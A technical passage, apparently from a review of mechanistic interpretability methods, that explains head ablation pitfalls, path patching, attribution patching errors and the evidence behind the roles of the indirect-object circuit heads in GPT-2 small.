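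They describe a head with no significant effect as "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because such a head may do a good deal in the intact model. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. For example, when name mover 9.9 is removed from GPT-2 small, other heads make up for most of its loss.

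An average over a test set can also hide a head that is needed only occasionally. A head that identifies which noun a pronoun refers to might determine the translation of a few sentences in a hundred, and removing it might barely change the overall BLEU score. Michel and colleagues found that the effects of removing heads partly carried over to other kinds of text, with correlations above 0.5 between two test sets for each model. This makes it less likely that the most influential heads stood out by chance, but it is little evidence about the many heads with effects near zero.

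These results are good evidence that the models could be made smaller. They are weak evidence that a particular head has no role.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang's study of GPT-2 small is mainly about how easily head ablation can mislead. Its first example is a programming error. While checking an existing program for head ablation, Huang found that it did not remove any heads.

Like most transformer code, the code for GPT-2 small joins the 64 numbers from each of a layer's 12 heads, $z_k$ for head $k$, into one list of 768 and multiplies it by the output matrix. Apart from a constant, the result is

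$$\text{layer output} = \sum_{k=0}^{11} W_O^{(k)} z_k$$

where $W_O^{(k)}$ is the block of the output matrix that belongs to head $k$. To remove head 3, a researcher has to set $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty program waited until after it and then set the fourth block of 64 numbers in the layer's output to zero.

The layer's output also has 768 numbers, so the program runs without an error. But each of those numbers is a sum over all 12 heads, so the program deletes one twelfth of the coordinates of every head's output and leaves the other eleven twelfths of head 3's output in place.

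Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads for the copying task, in which the model continues a repeated list of words. The effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again didn't overlap. The faulty version still produces a ranking, so a researcher who saw only its results would have no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

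Specialised software makes the error easier to avoid. TransformerLens is a library for inspecting and changing activations, and a standard example in its guide, *The Hook System*, zeroes a head at "hook_z", where each head's numbers are still separate. Researchers who write their own code can add an automatic test, as Huang did, to check that the intervention changes the chosen head's 64 numbers and no others.

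### Scores that have no room to move

GPT-2 small completes 99.5% of Huang's copying examples correctly and none of the arithmetic examples that serve as a control. Removing a head therefore can't lower accuracy on arithmetic, and it lowers accuracy on copying only if it changes the output enough to make another word the model's top prediction.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer. On the copying task this averages −0.83 nats, a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the top five heads lowers it by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce the probability from 44% to 29%. The right word could easily still be the model's first choice, in which case accuracy would not change. On arithmetic the average is −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%, and the log-probability can still rise or fall from there.

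Thresholds can also make a head look more important than it is. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit difference between two names. If the total difference is 2.5, removing any one head leaves the right name ahead, so all three look irrelevant. If the total is 0.5, removing any one reverses the answer, so each looks indispensable, even though the heads contribute the same amount in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors and recommend continuous scores for exploratory work.

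Some of the near-zero effects that Michel and colleagues found in translation may also be real changes that BLEU was too coarse to measure. BLEU depends only on the words the model finally chooses, so removing a head could make the model less confident about every word without changing the score.

Log-probability also has weaknesses. It hardly changes when the model is already almost certain. With only two candidate words, cutting the right word's lead from 8 logits to 5 lowers its log-probability by about 0.006 nats. Huang's copying task, at 44%, is far from that level of certainty. A more relevant weakness here is that log-probability, unlike the logit difference, doesn't compare the right word with a wrong one. A head could raise the right word's log-probability by making all the words in the list more likely, without helping to pick out the fourth.

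### Which heads to compare with

If a researcher measures 144 heads and reports the five largest effects, those effects will tend to be overestimates, because the selection favors heads that happened to score high on those examples. Huang guarded against this by choosing the heads on one half of the examples and measuring them on the other. The precaution made little difference, since the heads' rankings on the two halves were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.974).

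A second difficulty is that removing any head might do some harm. Huang therefore compared the chosen five heads with 1,000 random sets of five and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. Four of the chosen heads are in the first two layers, so without the second comparison the result might reflect only which layers the heads are in.

| Set of five heads | Mean loss on new copying examples (nats) | Range of the middle 90% of sets |
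|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No random set of either kind matched the effect of the chosen heads, so p = 0.001 in both cases, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. Being in an early layer explains very little of that effect.

Neither comparison accounts for the size of the disturbance, however. Setting a head to zero disturbs the model more if the head normally writes a long vector, and vector lengths can differ greatly between heads in the same layer. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for size in image classifiers. They mean-ablated whole blocks and recorded the shift this caused, then added the same shift with its entries shuffled in a second run. The shuffled shift has the same size and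 enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to anything the block computed.

In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with another kind of layer, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled shift lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled shift did. So the control can detect lost content, and in some models most of the small harm from removing one block comes from disturbing the network at that point. Blocks are much larger than heads, and these are not language models, but the same control would work for a single head. It would be a useful addition to Huang's experiment, which used only zero ablation. Huang acknowledges that zero is a value the model never saw in training and that some of the measured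 harm could come from this.

The chosen heads did not clearly pass the last comparison, which was with arithmetic. In the first run, removing one of them harmed copying by 0.139 nats more than it harmed arithmetic (p = 0.078). For random sets of heads this difference averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied widely. Huang had committed in advance to a larger run, with 500 examples per task instead of 200. In that run the difference for the chosen heads shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), though removing them still harmed copying far more than removing either kind of random set.

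This is not strong evidence that the heads are unspecific, because there was only one control task and GPT-2 small can't do it. In DistilGPT2, which can't do the arithmetic either, the same test gave a difference of 0.492 nats, compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001).

### What removing one head can support

Huang ranks claims from correlation up to mechanistic role. A well-controlled removal can establish an effect under intervention, the level at which Huang places the five heads in GPT-2 small. For the DistilGPT2 heads, there is some evidence for the next level up, a specific contribution, but only relative to one other task.

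Small effects are a less reliable basis for ranking heads than large ones. A small effect may mean that the head does nothing for the task, but it may also mean that other heads compensate for its removal, that the replacement kept the relevant signal, or that the score was too coarse.

Removing a head can have a large effect on a task even if the head doesn't carry out the task's main mechanism, as Huang's results on copying show. Copying is a standard case for induction heads. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on repeated random text and found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern. Neither is among the five heads with the largest effects in Huang's results, which are three heads in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. This is probably because several heads perform induction and can compensate when one is removed, while the later layers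 cannot replace some of what layer 0 supplies.

Huang does not claim this, and says that assigning a role to a head would require evidence from activation patching, tests of which inputs the head depends on, and changes along chosen directions.

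## Patching one path from a sender to a receiver

When a researcher replaces a head's output, every later component receives the change. Path patching sends the change to only one chosen component, so the researcher can test where a head's output goes as well as whether the head matters. For example, they can test whether head 8.6 acts on the query of head 9.9.

### The four passes

Wang and colleagues introduced the method. It needs an original prompt, a comparison prompt, a sender and a receiver. The sender is a head, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream. The original prompt is an IOI sentence, and the comparison prompt comes from the same template but has three unrelated names. To test the claim about 8.6 and 9.9, a researcher runs the model four times:

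1. Run the comparison prompt and record the output of 8.6.
2. Run the original prompt and record the outputs of all heads.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving 8.6 its output from the comparison prompt and holding every other head at its output from the second run. The MLPs and LayerNorm compute as usual. Save the query that 9.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the query of 9.9 with the saved one. Everything else computes as usual, and 8.6 has its normal output again.

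The effect of the path is the change in logit difference from the normal run to the fourth run. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads in the third run rules out indirect routes through another head. Heads 8.6 and 9.9 have no such routes between them because they are in adjacent layers. But if the sender were 7.3, the query of 9.9 might change only because a head in layer 8 had read the sender's output and passed it on. Since only heads move information between token positions, the freeze also means that a sender can affect a query at the last token only by writing at that token.

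Restoring the sender in the fourth run keeps its own contribution to the logits normal, along with its effects on other heads and on the keys and values of 9.9. These effects therefore can't explain a change in the output.

A route from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as part of the path. This could matter because Wang and colleagues found that removing all the MLPs left the model unable to do the task, even though removing any single one after the first layer did little harm. Nothing after the receiver is frozen, so later heads can offset some of the change. A small effect on the logit difference therefore doesn't prove that the sender had no effect on the receiver. To check that, a researcher has to look at the receiver itself, for example at how its attention changed.

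If the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth run only converts the saved stream into logits. The result is the sender's direct effect, including any effect that passes through MLPs.

Researchers can also patch several receivers together, such as the queries of all the name movers. The procedure saves each query separately and inserts them all in the last run, so it leaves out any effect that one receiver has on another's query. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced whole head outputs when they wanted to include these effects.

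### A small case

Suppose a sender writes 5 on the original prompt and 3 on the comparison prompt. A middle head reads the sender's output and writes −0.4 times it. The receiver reads the sum of the sender's and middle head's outputs.

| Run | Sender | Middle head | Receiver's input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | −2 | 3 | – |
| Ordinary patching | 3 | −1.2 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Path patching | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

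Under ordinary patching, the middle head responds to the smaller number and makes up for 0.8 of the loss, so the receiver's input falls by 1.2. Path patching holds the middle head at −2, so the receiver's input falls by 2. If the middle component were an MLP, the input would fall by 1.2 under path patching too, because path patching doesn't hold MLPs fixed.

The connection from sender to receiver carries a change of 2, but in the working model the receiver's input changes by only 1.2 when the sender's output changes. A researcher who wants to know what the sender supplies to the receiver needs the figure of 2. That figure comes from a combination of activations, a sender at 3 with a middle head at −2, that neither prompt produces by itself.

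### Testing a whole set of paths

A mechanism usually involves more than one connection. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended the method to claims about any set of paths from a model's input to its output. Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

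Four paths lead from the input to the output: through both layers, through either one alone, and through neither. The network computes $f_0(x)$ once and uses it twice, so changing it would alter two paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy each shared part until every path has an input of its own:

$$G_T(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = f_1\big(f_0(x_1) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_3) + x_4$$

With the same $x$ in all four places, this gives exactly the original output. To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use what $f_0$ writes, a researcher sets $x_1$ to the comparison prompt $x'$ and keeps the other three at $x$. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. This is Pearl's path-specific effect in a network with no randomness.

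Wang and colleagues change a path that may matter and look for a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do the reverse. They list the paths that they think matter, feed the comparison prompt to all the others at once, and expect no effect. Let $G_H(x, x')$ be the output of that run, and let $\delta$ measure how far apart two outputs are, such as the absolute difference in loss (the model's error in predicting the next token). The average unexplained effect is

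$$\text{AUE} = E\big[\delta\big(G(x),\, G_H(x, x')\big)\big]$$

and the proportion explained compares it with the effect of changing every path:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{E\big[\delta\big(G(x),\, G(x')\big)\big]}$$

The score is 100% if the listed paths reproduce the model's result on every example, and 0% if the list does no better than assuming that no path matters. A bad list can score below zero. But a poor list can also score well if the model is usually confident and right, because giving it an unrelated prompt then produces an enormous loss, and almost any list's loss is small by comparison. In these cases, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by a less extreme value, such as the loss from guessing uniformly.

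### An induction head with a second job

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test the standard account of induction. They trained a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They used the attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

Take the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", which the model splits so that "athan" is a separate token. The standard account makes three claims about how an induction head comes to predict "athan" at the end:

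- Its query depends only on the current token, "N".
- Its key at "athan" depends only on what head 0.0 wrote there, which is that "N" came just before.
- Its value depends only on the token "athan" itself.

They tested these claims on 100,000 held-out passages of web text. A score of 0% corresponds to the claim that the two induction heads don't matter at all. Testing that claim changed the loss on each token by 0.702 on average. Tested separately, the claim about values explained 64.1%, the claim about keys 53.3% and the claim about queries 48.7%. All three together explained only 28.2%.

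| Account of the two induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Any first-layer head may also pass on the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Queries and keys may depend on the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| Head 1.5 may also find words likely to recur | 73.5% |

The first revision accounts for several first-layer heads attending partly to the current token. Their output is then another version of that token, which the induction heads could have learned to read. This revision helped a good deal with values and queries but barely with keys, where the score rose to only 55.8%. Some of the information in the keys therefore had to come from further back. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, which would let the induction heads match a phrase instead of a single token. A window of three tokens was the shortest that worked well.

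To find what was still missing, they looked at tokens where the restricted model did worse than the full one. Many were words, such as "Newport", that had already appeared in the passage. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it attends to earlier words that are likely to be repeated, whatever came before them, and copies them. Allowing the keys of head 1.5 to carry the information needed for this raised the score to 73.5%.

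The higher score alone is not strong evidence of parroting, because adding paths usually raises the score, and including all paths gives 100% by definition. Two other results are more specific. Before the last revision, the account left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but more than half on repeated words outside the 200 most common tokens. Head 1.5 also kept attending to certain names, such as "Brazil" and "UFC", from many places in a passage.

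So "induction head" is a fair name for part of what head 1.5 does, but a researcher who had tested the head only on repeated sequences could easily have thought the name described everything it does.

### Sufficient paths and cancelling paths

A high score means that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three settle the result, so a list of only three scores 100% even though the other two have the same effect. Changing one path at a time would instead make all five seem unimportant, because the remaining four still settle the result.

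Paths can also cancel each other. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$ on the prompts in the study, the path through $f_0$ and the path around it each have a large effect, but together they contribute almost nothing. A list of paths can leave out both without lowering its score. In the small case above, suppose the middle head wrote −1 times the sender's output instead of −0.4 times. The receiver's input would then not depend on the sender, yet path patching would still measure a change of −2. The cancellation may hold only for the prompts used, so a list that scores well on them may not score well on others.

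Cancellation across examples is easier to avoid. If a change raises the loss by 1 on half of the examples and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average loss stays the same. The AUE still reflects the change because it takes the distance on each example before averaging.

Even a complete list of paths would not show what the heads compute. Path patching shows that head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9, but not whether head 8.6 sends a name, a position or something else.

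### Replacing the runs with a gradient

Testing every connection with exact path patching takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each later head has three inputs, so there are 28,512 possible connections. A single third run gives the saved inputs for all of a sender's receivers, but each connection needs its own fourth run, which adds up to about 5.7 million runs for 200 pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues avoided this by starting at the logits and working backwards, testing only connections to receivers they had already found.

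Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a much cheaper estimate. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope of the logit difference $Y$ with respect to every head's output at once. Multiplying the slope by the change in the head's output estimates the effect of the swap:

$$\text{effect} \approx \big(h(x') - h(x)\big) \cdot \nabla_h Y$$

For a single path, the slope is taken at the receiver's input instead. This version leaves out routes through MLPs, which Wang and colleagues include. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all the heads. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation needed to patch every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000.

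The estimate is exact only if the rest of the model is linear. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, and a gap of 4 between their scores gives the first name 98% of the attention. The swap closes the gap, so the first name's share falls to 50%, a drop of 48 percentage points. The estimate multiplies the slope of the softmax at 98% by 4, and because the softmax is almost flat there, it predicts a drop of only 7 points. For the reverse swap, from 50% to 98%, it predicts a rise of 100 points.

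*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the first of these errors as a known failure of edge attribution patching, the version of the method that scores connections. One remedy, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, so the average includes the steep part of the curve. *RelP* (2025) replaces the slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, another way of tracing an output back through a network, to get closer to exact patching with a similar amount of compute.

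In Nanda's tests on IOI, the estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of heads, but bad for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. This is partly because LayerNorm's rescaling matters little when one head changes but a lot when the whole residual stream does. The version for single paths recovered some of the main connections in the IOI circuit. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them by exact patching.

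### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching of whole components. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task.

Most of the error comes from the way later layers respond, not from any curve at the component itself. If $\delta$ is the change in a head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that output, then

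$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

The main term takes only one extra backward pass to compute. For large changes, dividing $\delta$ into several steps and correcting each one works better.

| Model and task | Uncorrected error | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
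| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well for IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M the changes are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. For factual recall, where the comparison prompt contains a random token, even five steps hardly help.

An error of 18% may be harmless in a first search. On IOI in GPT-2, the uncorrected estimates still identified 95% of the 20 most influential heads. But the estimated effect of head 4.11 was more than four times too low, which ranked it 27th instead of 7th. A researcher who followed up only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, though Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head, based on path patching and its attention on random text.

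A few exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that in a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. They measured each head's error on some prompts and used it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on others. In two Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion. On a single prompt, where they could learn only one correction for all components, the reduction was at most 26%. Zhang and colleagues note that small errors in the estimates for individual components don't guarantee that a circuit built from those estimates will work.

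Edge attribution patching takes less compute than exact patching, but it sometimes fails. *Failure by Interference* (2025) investigated why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses. In early trials, edge attribution patching found no circuit that accounted for a reasonable share of the model's performance, so the study returned to exact patching and tested only the heads to reduce the work.

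### Keeping token positions apart

Automated searches often save effort by giving each connection a single score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two problems with this. A connection that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero. A connection with small effects at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token, and many heads in the IOI circuit have their effect at a single token.

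For IOI in GPT-2 small, the first problem (letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions) changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%. Using different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. The second problem affected a similar share to the first, 17.5%.

Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position. It also adds connections between positions by calculating how a head's output would change if one token's key or value, or the head's query, came from the comparison prompt. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the resulting circuits had far fewer connections than ordinary ones and matched the model about as well.

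The scores are still gradient estimates, so they contain approximation errors. The prompts also have to line up. When they differ in length, Haklay and colleagues have a language model divide them into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. This loses any difference between the tokens within a span, and the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. Wang and colleagues didn't face the first problem, because they chose the patching positions by hand.

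### Testing fewer heads

Another way to save time is to run exact path patching on fewer heads. *APP* (Accelerated Path Patching; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that look unimportant on both of two quick measures. One uses the size of a head's weights and activations. The other uses the difference between its activations on the two prompts, which favors heads that respond to the task. This removed 56% of heads on average, and the whole procedure needed between 60% and 93% less computation than path patching on the full model.

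They judged the circuits by running each one with all other heads set to their comparison values and measuring how much of the logit difference survived. Averaged over five tasks and four models, it was 70% for the faster method and 76% for full path patching. The loss was much greater in some cases:

| IOI circuit | Heads | Logit difference kept | Share of full method's heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
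| GPT-2 small, full path patching | 21 | 97% | – |
| GPT-2 small, accelerated | 19 | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-2 large, full path patching | 193 | 93% | – |
| GPT-2 large, accelerated | 92 | 68% | 48% |

The last column overstates what the faster method misses if the full method includes heads that it shouldn't. Both methods automatically select heads whose effects stand out from the rest, and Andersen and colleagues say that neither reliably finds the smallest circuit that works. But in GPT-2 large, the faster method's circuit also keeps much less of the logit difference, so at least some of the missing heads contributed to it. The quick measures had discarded many of the missing heads before path patching began, so those heads were never tested as senders and couldn't be given a role.

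## How the heads of the indirect-object circuit got their roles

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the model's answer. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Each round of path patching produced a short list of heads and showed which input later in the model they affect. The heads' names came from further tests, and some names have much better support than others.

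| Receiver | Heads with a clear effect | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Final stream at END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (help) | name movers |
| Final stream at END | 10.7, 11.10 (hurt) | negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers at END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads at S2 | 0.1, 3.0 | duplicate-token heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads at S2 | 5.5, 6.9 | induction heads |
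| Keys of the induction heads at the token after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 | previous-token heads |

These are 15 of the circuit's 26 heads. Eight more are backup name movers, which copy the name more strongly when the name movers are ablated. The other three are weaker heads that affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

Researchers now use these labels as a reference when they test AI agents on interpretability work. An agent can reproduce the labels without confirming them, because its training data may have included descriptions of the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 correctly lists 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but also lists 7.6, which isn't in the circuit, as an S-inhibition head.

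### From the logits to the name movers

In the first round, Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the final stream at END. The logit difference fell sharply when they patched 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose sharply when they patched 10.7 or 11.10. So the first three heads favor "Mary" over "John" without going through another head. But the result doesn't show whether they raise the logit for "Mary" or lower the one for "John", whether an MLP has to convert their output first, or whether they would have the same effect with other names.

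The first hint of the name movers' role was that they put, on average, 0.59 of their attention on the right name. If they copy the names they attend to, their output along a name's unembedding row should grow with their attention to that name. Over 500 sentences, the correlation between the two was above 0.81.

To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score from each head's weights:

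1. Take the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's $W_O W_V$. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix to get logits.
4. Count a success if the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

Across 1,000 samples, each name mover succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of $W_O W_V$ before computing their score. These heads then scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

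The copy score leaves out the outputs that eight more layers have added to the stream by the time a head in layer 9 reads it. The score also checks only for a place in the top five, so it doesn't measure how strongly the head writes. But path patching measures how much the head's output matters in real sentences, and the correlation comes from real sentences too. Together they make "name mover" the best-supported label in the circuit, although "name" may be too narrow, because most of the heads that copy names in this task also raised the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens.

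Attention patterns alone would have been a poor guide to these roles. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selected heads in a Pythia model of about 1 billion parameters for having the attention pattern of name movers. Removing them improved performance on IOI by 7 percentage points, and the paper concludes that they correlate with the behaviour but don't cause it. That conclusion may be too strong, because head 9.6 in GPT-2 small passes every test above, yet removing it also raised the logit difference in the resample ablations of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Patching the direct paths from the Pythia heads and computing their copy scores would be more informative than removing them.

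### From the name movers to the S-inhibition heads

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Their attention to "Mary" depends on their queries and keys, but Wang and colleagues patched only the queries. They reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably contains little about the task, because the name comes early in the sentence. The model computes that key before it reaches the second "John", so the key can't reflect which name will be repeated. The argument is sensible, but they didn't test it by patching the keys, and it doesn't apply to the key at the second "John".

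Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a clear effect through the queries. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore normally reduce attention to the subject's name, which is why they are called "S-inhibition heads".

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. If they copied that name, they would raise the logit of the wrong answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied a stricter copying test that counts only the highest logit. Head 9.9 scored 100% and the S-inhibition heads scored 0%.

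"S-inhibition" describes an effect on another head's attention. It leaves open what these heads write into the stream to produce that effect.

### Separating the name from its position

The S-inhibition heads could be sending the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). Both signals have the same effect in any single IOI sentence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the original sentence but replaced the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on a different IOI sentence, and let the change affect every later component. They chose the other sentences so that the repeated name, its position in the opening clause, or both differed from the original.

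The original sentence in this example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The first column of each row below lists, in order, the three names in a sentence that could supply the replacement outputs. The last column comes from a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results.

| Names in the other sentence | Repeated name | Its position | Logit difference | Formula |
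|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | same | same | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna, Tom, Tom | unrelated | same | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | swapped | same | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | same | swapped | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Anna, Tom, Anna | unrelated | swapped | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | swapped | swapped | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The formula is

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

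where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position is the same and −1 if it is swapped, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the name is the same, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is swapped. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. When the two signals conflict, the model follows the position. If the heads signal "John" but also "the first name", the logit difference is −0.99, so the model prefers "John" to "Mary".

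The effects of the two signals are also nearly additive. Swapping only the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54 and swapping only the name lowers it by 1.78, for a total of 6.32, while swapping both lowers it by 6.71. The formula's predictions are too low in all six cases, by 0.28 on average, so it leaves out a small advantage for the right name that doesn't depend on either signal.

Removing the heads could not have shown whether they send the name, the position, or both. In all three cases, the name movers would lose the signal that steers them, and the logit difference would fall towards zero. Swapping the name and the position separately distinguishes the cases, because a swap has an effect only if the heads send the information being changed. Both swaps have an effect, so the heads must send both signals.

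The fully swapped case is also harder to explain as damage. The model now prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary", and the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it. Merely disrupting the heads would be unlikely to reverse the preference so cleanly. The four heads must be passing on information that the name movers can use, which in this case was wrong for the sentence.

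*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats the experiment on its own prompts without the unrelated names. Its best fit is $0.048 + 2.005\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\,S_{\text{tok}}$, which is close to the original result. The benchmark now scores methods on how well they change one signal without changing the other. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the target values in this test come from the fitted formula, not from measurements of the model.

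*MIB* also tests whether different heads carry the two signals, by swapping the outputs of one, two or three of the four heads. For position, swapping heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together came closest to the formula, with a mean squared error of 2.45. For the name, swapping a single head worked best, either 7.9 (2.80) or 8.10 (2.82), and every set of three did much worse, with errors from 6.8 to 10.2. This is probably because the heads carry both signals, so swapping the whole output of several heads to change the name also changes the position. If so, a label such as "the token-signal head" would not fit any of them well.

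### From the S-inhibition heads to the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads send information about where the first "John" is, but they attend to the second one. Some earlier head must therefore have written the position of the first "John" into the stream at the second. Wang and colleagues looked for it by patching heads at S2 to the values of the S-inhibition heads. (Patching to their queries had no significant effect.)

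Four heads mattered, and Wang and colleagues grouped them by attention pattern. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, which suggests that they detect repeated tokens. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first, as induction heads do. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads for their keys, so Wang and colleagues then patched the paths from other heads to the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at the token after the first "John". They found heads 4.11 and 2.2, which both attend mainly to the previous token.

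At this point the heads' labels were based on attention patterns in sentences that all repeat a name in the same way. To test the labels on other text, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence followed by a copy of itself. This text has no grammar or names, so a head that still shows its pattern must be responding to the repetition or the order of the tokens.

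- **Duplicate-token heads:** 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three heads that attended most from a token to its earlier occurrence.
- **Previous-token heads:** 4.11 and 2.2 attended more to the previous token than any other heads.
- **Induction heads:** besides their strong induction pattern, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token.

These tests make it unlikely that the attention patterns are a quirk of the IOI sentences. Only the last test gives evidence about what a head writes. The evidence for the duplicate-token heads' role is where they attend and how the S-inhibition heads use their output.

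Wang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position was swapped. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that the same replacement caused in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. So the duplicate-token and induction heads supply nearly all of the position signal and almost none of the name signal. The S-inhibition heads probably get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

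Patching to the *keys* of the S-inhibition heads identified the three weaker heads. Wang and colleagues call 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head and 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads, and suggest that they amplify the position signal. These labels are much less secure. Head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the token after the first "John", and 5.9 also attends to tokens before the name. Head 0.10 didn't stand out on random tokens, and on ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current token, but attends to an earlier occurrence when that token is a repeated name. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through the keys, where their effect is the opposite of the one they have through the values.

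### What the position signal says

The swaps show that the order of the names matters, but changing the order changes several things at once: whether the subject comes first or second, how far apart its two mentions are, and which words surround the first mention. Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position. They took the S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moves every name to the right, and the logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57). They expected the signal to be mostly about the distance between the two mentions, but left the question open.

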